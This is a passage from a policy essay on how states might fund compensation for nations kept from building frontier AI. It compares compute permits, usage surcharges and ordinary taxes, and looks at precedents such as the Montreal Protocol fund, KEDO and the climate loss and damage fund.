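A government could also charge for training before it happens. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph suggests copying the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would decide which training runs are risky, cap the computation available for them, and require developers to hold permits. Developers could trade the permits, and those with better safeguards would need fewer.

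Suppose a regulator caps frontier training at 10^27 operations a year and auctions 100 permits for 10^25 operations each. If they sell for $200 million apiece, the auction raises $20 billion. A run of 10^26 operations would normally need ten permits. A developer with strong safeguards might need only eight and pay $1.6 billion, while a careless one might need fifteen and pay $3 billion.

The permit scheme comes closest to polluter pays, and its discount for safeguards answers the complaint that a flat charge on computing treats careful and reckless developers alike. Permits would still undercharge efficient developers. Christoph admits that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split their training to stay below the threshold. In the European carbon market, regulators at first issued too many permits and the price crashed, but emissions under the scheme have since fallen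 by about 47 percent.

Permits are hard to dodge because developers have to buy them before they build anything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar proposal, which would auction permits for computing power and robots and share the proceeds among citizens.

Christoph would spend the revenue on auditors, testing facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. That is aid again, but the same auction could pay compensation if nations owned the permits first. If the regulator gave out permits by population and nations sold them to developers, a restricted nation with 5 percent of the world's people would receive $1 billion from the $20 billion auction without having to prove its losses. This is close to Nozick's idea of handing out limited permits by lot with a right to sell them. But the payment wouldn't match each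 nation's loss, and under a complete halt there would be no permits to sell.

### Ordinary taxes

The simplest method is for each government to pay its contribution from the taxes it already collects. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, opposes special taxes on AI and prefers broad taxes on consumption. These are easy to collect, but they take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend more of what they earn. A progressive income tax better matches people's ability to pay.

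Compensation is small enough for ordinary taxes to cover. A $60 billion bill is about 0.05 percent of a world output of $110 trillion. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) studies a far more expensive plan, a basic income for every American that would total 11 percent of national output. In its model, a government that captured 15 percent of AI companies' income could fund the plan once AI made automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as automation does today. Raising the share to a third would lower that threshold to 3.2 times, and going on to nationalise the companies would lower it by much less. A host state therefore doesn't need to own its AI companies to raise a lot of money from them.

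Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that politicians are arguing about which tax to adopt before deciding what it is for. Designers of a fund for restricted nations would have the same problem, because each method of charging suits a different principle.

| Method | Who gets the bill | Principle it mostly follows | When money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
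| Windfall Clause | Companies with enormous profits | Beneficiary pays | Perhaps never |
| Surcharge on use | Sellers of AI services | Beneficiary pays | As soon as people buy AI |
| Auctioned permits | Companies that train large models | Polluter pays | Before each large training run |
| Ordinary taxes | Governments, then taxpayers | Ability to pay, if richer people pay higher rates | Every year |

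### Who ends up paying

AI companies can often pass much of a charge on to their customers. Suppose a fund charges them $60 billion to compensate restricted nations, and they recover 70 percent of it by raising prices. Customers then pay $42 billion, and the companies' shareholders and staff bear the other $18 billion. If a tenth of the customers' spending comes from restricted nations, those nations pay $4.2 billion towards their own compensation. To leave them $60 billion better off, the fund would have to charge about $64.5 billion.

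Some restricted nations could even lose money under the scheme. A restricted nation that suffered 1 percent of the losses would receive $600 million, but if it accounted for 5 percent of the world's spending on AI, its people and businesses would pay $2.1 billion more for AI services.

How much of a charge a company passes on to its customers depends on the kind of charge. Suppose a developer sells subscriptions for $20 a month because that price earns it the most money. A fixed bill of $1 billion for models it trained in 2024 doesn't change its best price, so its shareholders bear most of the cost. A $2 surcharge on every subscription makes each sale less profitable, so the developer will raise its price. Charging for past conduct is therefore better than taxing use for making builders pay. But a fixed bill could drive a weak company out of business, and its surviving rivals might then raise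 their prices.

Whether the government bills the company or the customer for a surcharge on sales also makes little difference. If the price is $20 and 70 percent of a $2 surcharge reaches the customer, the customer pays $21.40 and the company keeps $19.40. If the government billed the customer directly, the company would have to cut its price to $19.40 to keep the same customers, who would still pay $21.40 in total.

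This undermines an equal split between producers, consumers and governments. Suppose each group owes $20 billion of a $60 billion bill, and the producers' and consumers' shares are both collected as surcharges on sales. Consumers would bear 70 percent of the combined $40 billion, or $28 billion, and producers would bear $12 billion.

A fund could protect restricted nations by exempting their customers from any surcharge. This is easy with a token tax, since the provider already has to know where the customer is. It is harder with compute permits, because they add to the cost of a model that everyone uses. The fund could instead add the expected price increase to each nation's payment.

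### Charging a firm and its home state for the same thing

If the fund bills both states and companies, it may charge twice for the same contribution to the danger. Country J's $33 billion bill included $16.2 billion for its capacity and $16.8 billion for its contribution to the danger. If the fund sent J's government the whole bill and also charged J's companies the $16.8 billion, it would collect $49.8 billion from J.

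The fund could prevent this by deducting the companies' payments from the part of J's bill that covers contribution. J's taxpayers would still owe the $16.2 billion, because that part is based on their wealth, which the companies' payments don't reduce. J might object that it would pay more than other rich countries that have no AI industry, but it would do so only because its companies helped to cause the loss.

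Tax deductions create the opposite problem. The US federal tax rate on company profits is 21 percent. If J had the same rate and let its companies deduct the $16.8 billion, they would pay about $3.5 billion less in tax, which J's other taxpayers would have to make up. A treaty could forbid the deduction.

O'Keefe and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the Windfall Clause. If a government heavily taxed a company's windfall after the company had promised to give part of it away, the combined burden might be excessive. They tentatively suggest that an appropriate tax should replace the clause, and that an independent global body could decide whether a given tax qualifies. They would accept a well-designed global tax as a replacement, but not a badly designed national one. A tax that paid for American jobs, however well designed, would do nothing for Thailand, so it shouldn't cancel a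 debt to Thailand.

Under beneficiary pays, a company and its home state may each owe part of the same gain, because tax divides it between them. In the earlier example, AI companies earned $10 billion more in profit because restrictions kept out competitors. If their home state taxed that at 21 percent, it would owe $2.1 billion and the companies would owe the remaining $7.9 billion. But large companies often pay less than the official rate. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Microsoft's effective federal rate was 2.4 percent, and at that rate the companies would owe nearly all of the $10 billion.

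### Profits from customers in other countries

An American AI company may earn much of its profit from customers in France, Kenya or Brazil, and it is not obvious which governments should be able to tax that profit. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinationals can move ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries and record the profit there. When they do, neither their home state nor their customers' states collect much.

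Several European countries responded to this with digital services taxes, which charge large technology companies for business they do in the country. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that kept them. It could do the same to countries that taxed AI, and a small country would struggle to resist. Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries act together, citing the European Union, which passed strict privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

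A restricted nation could tax AI use within its own borders, but it couldn't compensate itself that way. Suppose its people spend $1 billion a year on foreign AI services, and a 10 percent tax on that spending raises $100 million. If the companies pass on 70 percent of the tax, the nation's own people pay $70 million and the companies pay only $30 million. The nation may also lose the services if the companies decide that the market isn't worth the trouble.

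A restricted nation would do better with a claim on the companies' worldwide profits, but that would require the cooperation of the states that host the companies. Unlike France and Kenya, restricted nations have a claim to the extra $10 billion. France can say that the company profits from French customers, but those customers got something for their money. The countries where the customers live could still argue with the company's home state over how to tax the other $50 billion.

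## How existing funds for restraint and loss have been paid for

A levy on AI companies needs the consent of the states that host them, so it matters what has led governments to agree to pay in the past. They have promised money to countries that left oil in the ground, gave up useful chemicals, froze nuclear reactors, suffered climate disasters or kept forests standing. Some of these promises produced billions of dollars and others almost nothing.

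### Oil under a national park

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid Ecuador half of what the oil would earn. He asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years. The oil would have met world demand for only about nine days, but burning it would have released some 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so contributors would have paid about $9 for each tonne avoided.

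The United Nations Development Programme held the money in a trust fund. Contributors received certificates that Ecuador promised to redeem if it ever drilled. Governments, companies and individuals could give whatever amount they chose. By August 2013 the fund held about $13 million, less than 0.4 percent of the target. Correa cancelled the plan and said the world had failed Ecuador.

Ecuador had appealed to shared responsibility, because rich countries had emitted most of the carbon dioxide and could afford to help. This argument combined polluter pays with ability to pay, and most of the governments Ecuador approached did not accept it. Germany's parliament had supported the idea, but its development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to pay a country for not doing something, partly because other countries might ask for the same. Germany later helped to protect the park through ordinary aid.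 Donors had some reason to doubt Ecuador's promise, because Correa kept a drilling plan ready the whole time.

Ecuador began pumping the oil in 2016. In 2023, 59 percent of voters chose to stop, with no payment from abroad. Niebel might take this as proof that the payment was unnecessary, but it could equally show that a country may hold back for its own reasons and still bear alone the cost of restraint that benefits everyone.

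### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, many of them refrigerants. Poorer countries had hardly used these chemicals but wanted refrigerators too. China and India stayed out of the treaty until richer countries offered to help with the cost through the Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991.

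The fund pays the agreed incremental cost, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. If a refrigerator factory spends $3 million on new equipment and then saves $1 million on materials, the incremental cost is $2 million. If an American company owns 40 percent of the factory, the fund pays only for the other 60 percent, or $1.2 million. A committee with equal numbers of members from richer and poorer countries must approve the figure. The fund also pays producers to close. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to end its production of CFCs, the best known of these chemicals, over about ten years.

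A fund for frontier AI that followed this rule would pay for local chips and data centers that a restriction had made useless. It would not pay for American-owned data centers in Malaysia. Nor would it pay for a country's lost chance to build frontier AI later, since a country without existing facilities would have nothing to convert. Most restricted nations would therefore receive very little.

The richer parties divide the cost by the UN scale of assessments, which the General Assembly adopts every three years to share out the UN's budget. The notes to the 2024–2026 funding decision, which the treaty's Ozone Secretariat publishes, refer to this scale. The scale starts from each country's share of world income, lowers it for countries with heavy debts or low average incomes, and caps the largest payer at 22 percent. The rule is therefore a form of ability to pay, though unlike Greenhouse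 Development Rights it uses average incomes instead of individual ones.

The cap favours the United States, which had 30 percent of the world's capacity to pay in the earlier examples. On a $20 billion bill, it would owe $4.4 billion instead of $6 billion. China's share of the full UN scale is now about 20 percent, but it counts as a developing country under the ozone treaty. It therefore owes the Multilateral Fund nothing, and it has received more from the fund than any other country. If an AI treaty copied the ozone treaty's list of payers, China would owe nothing for a danger that its companies help to create.

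The payers accepted this rule for one problem only. The US government at first opposed a new fund, and the parties wrote into the treaty that the arrangement would not prejudge what they did about other environmental issues. The payers also had their own reasons to pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency had calculated that phasing out the chemicals would save Americans far more than it cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer, and growing use in China and India could have undone much of that gain. American companies also sell the substitutes. E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* quotes Kevin Fay, the head of an industry coalition, as saying that American support for the treaty's international work helps promote American technology and jobs.

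The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 add up to $6.2 billion, but contributors have paid less because money left over from one period can count again in the next. The fund has achieved a lot with this money. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In 2016, the parties also agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that the fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each.

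Governments recently agreed to contribute less. The $965 million budget for 2024–2026 included $525.6 million in new contributions, or $175.2 million a year, according to InforMEA's *Decision XXXV/1*. For 2027–2029, the treaty's expert panel estimated that poorer countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new. New contributions will fall by almost a third, and the whole package covers little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

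A scale of contributions therefore doesn't guarantee enough money. It fixes each country's share, but the payers still have to agree on the total, and they may stop paying. In 2025 President Trump proposed cancelling American funding for the treaty as part of a plan to take back $437 million from international programmes, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ, 2025). The UN's own budget, which uses the same scale, has fallen short mainly because members have not paid their dues. Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* singles out the United States among them.

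### Reactors for a frozen nuclear programme

North Korea made the closest bargain so far to what a restricted nation might want. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze a small working reactor and stop building two larger ones, all of which could have produced plutonium for bombs. In return, an international group would build two modern reactors that were harder to misuse. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to offset the energy it had given up. The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in 1995 to carry this out, and the European Union joined later.

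The oil compensated North Korea for an opportunity cost, and the agreement described it that way. The new reactors would have supplied 2,000 megawatts, about eight times the 255 megawatts expected from the frozen ones. North Korea was supposed to repay their cost without interest over 20 years, but much of their value was still an inducement to sign.

KEDO had no formula for dividing the cost, so its members negotiated. They estimated that the reactors would cost $4.6 billion. South Korea promised 70 percent of the actual cost, about $3.2 billion, and Japan promised about $1 billion. The European Union promised much smaller sums. The United States took responsibility for the fuel oil and agreed to seek money for any shortfall in the reactor budget. It had negotiated the deal and had the largest economy of the group, but it promised the least for the reactors.

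This division roughly follows the policy beneficiary version of beneficiary pays, in which those whom restraint protects should pay for it. South Korea and Japan had the most to fear from a North Korean bomb, and both accepted this as a reason to pay. South Korea also had other reasons, since its companies would build the reactors to a South Korean design and it might inherit them if the two Koreas united. It could afford its share, unlike Country B, the poor country in the earlier example that could owe the most under this version.

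The US Congress disliked the agreement and approved money for the oil grudgingly, so deliveries were often late. Japan suspended its support for a while in 1998 after North Korea fired a missile over it. KEDO's members had hoped to finish the first reactor by 2003, but workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the nuclear treaty. KEDO abandoned the reactors in 2006 after spending about $1.5 billion on them, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon a few months later.

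Each side could say that the other had broken the bargain first. A nation that gave up frontier AI in return for large data centers on its soil would face the same problem, because the payers would have years to slow down and the nation would have years to cheat. Yearly payments for a yearly verified freeze would leave each side with less to lose if the other broke the deal. The fuel oil shipments worked this way and did better than the reactors, since North Korea received about 3.5 million tonnes before the shipments stopped.

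### Loss without liability

The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage pays for harm instead of restraint. Governments agreed in 2022 to create it for developing countries that suffer from storms, droughts, rising seas and other effects of climate change. Many of those countries see it as a form of polluter pays. Rich countries agreed to it only after a disclaimer that the Paris Agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. Governments stated this when they adopted the agreement in 2015 and repeated it when they set up the fund, so the payers describe the money as aid.

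Pledges to the fund stood at $817 million in March 2026, of which governments had paid in $446 million, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks climate finance. It adds that all contributions are voluntary, that governments have not agreed on a way to secure lasting funding, and that the first formal round of new contributions will start in 2027 at the earliest. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, the fund expected only about $129 million more between 2026 and 2028.

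Pledges to the loss and damage fund followed neither responsibility nor wealth. At the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, the United States pledged $17.5 million, or 2.6 percent of the $661 million that governments promised. Greenhouse Development Rights had assigned the United States 33 percent of the world's climate costs for 2010. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the summit, pledged $100 million, although the climate convention doesn't list it as a developed country and so doesn't require it to pay. In March 2025 the United States left the fund's board.

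In a statement reported in Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*, developing countries on the fund's board put economic damage at about $395 billion in 2025, when the fund had $348 million available, less than a tenth of one percent of that. The fund's first round of grants totals $250 million for 2025 and 2026 together, according to the climate convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 2025). ActionAid USA complained in *Starved for Resources* (July 2026) that the fund had not yet paid anything to affected communities, and blamed much of the delay on the World Bank, which hosts the fund.

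The fund came under pressure in August 2026, when floods devastated parts of Nepal and China. Its board held an emergency meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million to test a way of accepting requests at any time. COP31, the climate summit in Antalya that November, changed little. PINA's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026) reports that the fund's chief executive, Ibrahim Cheikh Diong, told Pacific leaders there that the fund had to move "from being ridiculous to being relevant".

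*Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), published by Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries, describes the negotiations. The least developed countries wanted the summit to call on developed countries for new, predictable grants. The Arab Group asked for a reference to a passage agreed in Dubai that urges developed countries to contribute. The European Union, supported by Canada, objected that this went against efforts to shorten the text, and Switzerland wanted wording that referred to all sources of funding. By the end, the negotiators had dropped even a sentence recognising that adequate and predictable resources were important. This dispute over a few words about a voluntary fund suggests how strongly rich countries would resist a treaty that said they owed restricted nations compensation.

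### Forests and investment returns

Brazil designed the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, launched in November 2025, to avoid this argument. The fund will use "investments rather than aid", according to Devex's *The untold origins of COP30's flagship multibillion-dollar forest facility*. Under the original plan, governments and philanthropists would provide $25 billion, which would attract another $100 billion from private investors. The fund would invest the full $125 billion at a higher return than it owes on that money.

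Mongabay's *Brazil's forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025) reports that the fund's profits go first to private investors, then to the sponsoring governments, and that forest countries receive what remains. The fund aims to pay these countries $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest, with a fifth going to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Satellites would monitor the forest, and a country that let it shrink or degrade would receive less.

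Because forest countries are paid last, they bear much of the risk. Suppose the fund invests $50 billion, earns 7 percent and owes its investors and sponsors 5 percent. It earns $3.5 billion, pays out $2.5 billion and has $1 billion left, enough for 250 million hectares at $4 each. If the return falls to 6 percent, only $500 million is left, and the countries receive half as much for protecting the same amount of forest.

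The $4 also isn't based on what a country gives up, which may be far more where the land would suit cattle or soybeans and almost nothing deep in the Amazon. None of the three principles sets the contributions either. If all goes well, sponsors get their money back, so they contribute by taking on risk and forgoing any higher interest they could have earned elsewhere. A government that lends $500 million at 4 percent, when it could get 5 percent on a similar loan, gives up $5 million a year.

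Governments have found this easier to accept. They announced more than $5.5 billion at the fund's launch, according to COP30's *Over USD 5.5 Billion Announced for Tropical Forest Forever Facility*, including up to $3 billion from Norway and $1 billion each from Brazil and Indonesia. But REDD-Monitor's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility has raised just over US$2 billion* counted only the money without conditions attached and found that nearly all of it came from Brazil and Indonesia, two of the countries the fund is meant to pay.

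Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) reports that the total had reached $7.8 billion by the Antalya summit, $2.2 billion short of the 2026 target. Brazil now describes the whole fund as a $50 billion first stage. The new money in Antalya was $88 million from philanthropists. Britain repeated its promise of a £400 million loan, and the Netherlands repeated its promise of $500 million over ten years. Indonesia said it would invest once Brazil had made its own contribution.

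Norway will pay only if the fund reaches $10 billion by the end of 2026, and it will provide no more than 20 percent of the total. It would therefore owe the full $3 billion only if the fund reached $15 billion. The $7.8 billion appears to include that full amount, because the other governments' announced pledges come to a little under $5 billion. If so, the fund is further from its target than the $7.8 billion suggests, because at $10 billion Norway would provide $2 billion and the others would have to provide $8 billion.

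A fund for restricted nations could work in the same way, and no government would have to admit that it owed anything. But to pay out $20 billion a year from a margin of 2 percentage points, the fund would have to invest $1 trillion.

### Why some funds received money

| Fund | How payers divided the cost | Money sought | Money that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasuní | Voluntary gifts | $3.6 billion | About $13 million |
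| Multilateral Fund | UN scale, among richer countries | At least $1.23 billion for 2027–2029 | $695 million agreed, about half of it new |
| KEDO (reactors) | Negotiated shares | $4.6 billion | About $1.5 billion, until the project ended |
| Loss and damage | Voluntary gifts | No agreed target | $446 million by March 2026 |
| Forest facility | Voluntary loans and investments | $10 billion by the end of 2026 | $7.8 billion pledged, much of it conditional |

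A binding scale helps because each payer's agreement to give more brings in money from the others too. When the United States agrees to put another $1 into the Multilateral Fund under a 22 percent share, the total rises by about $4.55, whereas $1 given to the loss and damage fund adds only that dollar. Norway has tried to create the same effect in the forest facility by capping its share at 20 percent, so that each of its dollars needs four from others. But KEDO raised more than a billion dollars without a standing scale, so a scale can't be the whole explanation.

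The size of the bill doesn't explain much about which funds governments pay for either. Yasuní would have cost the world about $277 million a year, not far from the $175 million a year in new money that governments agreed to give the Multilateral Fund for 2024–2026. Governments funded the Multilateral Fund but let Yasuní fail. Size matters more for a fund that governments already want. The American share of that $175 million is about $38.5 million a year, or 11 cents per American. Under polluter pays, the American share of a $20 billion AI bill would be about $40 per American, more than 300 times as much.

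Payments have most closely followed the payers' own interests. Governments paid when the recipients could otherwise have hurt them. China and India could have released large amounts of ozone-destroying chemicals, and North Korea could have built a bomb. By contrast, Ecuador's oil was too small a share of the world's supply to affect any donor much, and a flooded village in Nepal cannot harm the countries that warmed the climate. The principle behind each claim seems to have mattered less. Compensation for climate damage has the strongest moral case of the five claims, but the people affected have so far received nothing.

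Governments would have a strong motive to pay a country that was close to building a frontier system and could not easily be stopped. But if a few states control the supply of chips, they can stop most other countries without paying them. Payments based on the payers' interest would therefore go to a handful of capable countries, and Country B would get neither the 80 cents a person that it lost nor the subscriptions it needed.

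### What exists for AI

The closest thing to an international AI fund is a United Nations proposal. In September 2024, governments asked the Secretary-General to work out ways of financing AI capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills, data and computing power they need to use AI. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* specifies that the financing should be voluntary and serve sustainable development, and does not mention restraint.

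UN Secretary-General António Guterres reported back in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the aim as helping every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". In a later speech, published by the United Nations, Guterres listed possible sources and forms of help, including philanthropy, cheap loans, computing credits, regional centers and fellowships. He also announced consultations on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development.

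At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund. He called this less than 1 percent of a single technology company's annual revenue and warned that countries without investment would be "logged out" of the AI age (UN Geneva, 2026). He was still calling on governments to create the fund. They had instead agreed to a cheaper network for exchange and cooperation on AI capacity-building (South Asian Herald, 2026). Guterres's term ends at the end of 2026, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

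Even the full $3 billion would cover subscriptions for one person in ten in Country B for only two and a half years.

The fund would be aid. Guterres justified it partly by the payers' interest, since companies gain when more people use AI, but he did not argue that rich countries owe the money for having caused a danger or a loss. A country could receive help without giving anything up, and one that had given up frontier AI would have no special claim. The restrictions could also interfere with the plan. If the UN opened a regional center in Thailand or Brazil, the supplier of its advanced chips might first need an American licence.

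*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative in December 2025, does include restraint. It combines redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Benefits would flow "under conditions of safety", which resembles the nuclear bargain. But the framework defines benefit-sharing as a fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, so a country that never had a chance of building frontier AI would have as strong a claim as one that gave it up. The framework has no budget, and no government has committed itself to it.

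### What the leading states offer

Neither the United States nor China has publicly accepted that it owes anything to countries kept from building frontier AI, whether by its own actions or by a possible treaty. The US government has rejected central control of AI by international bodies. Since July 2025 it has promoted exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to its allies, so it is mainly offering to sell AI to other countries. China presents itself as a partner of developing countries. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024 and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI in 2025, in both cases promising help without treating it as a debt.

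Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that such offers mostly serve the rivalry between the two countries. They compare benefit-sharing to foreign aid as a form of soft power, and think it may have larger effects because middle powers have less AI than aid to offer. A developing country has to choose a supplier and then depends on it. They think researchers can make this worse by designing schemes that appeal to Washington because they strengthen American dominance. Both later helped write the Oxford framework.

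Some earlier promises to share benefits have disappointed. Poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but seldom received a fair share of the resulting products. Governments also declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, but most countries still have little part in it. These cases are better grounds for distrusting vague promises than for distrusting all promises, since the Multilateral Fund delivered benefits to poorer countries under a treaty with clear duties on both sides.

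Rivalry could also let a restricted nation demand more. During the Cold War, many poor countries obtained aid from one superpower by threatening to turn to the other. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, a huge market for American AI companies, could demand better terms, including access to frontier systems and the means to develop them locally. India might succeed, but it would be using its bargaining power to obtain an inducement. A small country with the same loss per person but no market to offer could not do the same.
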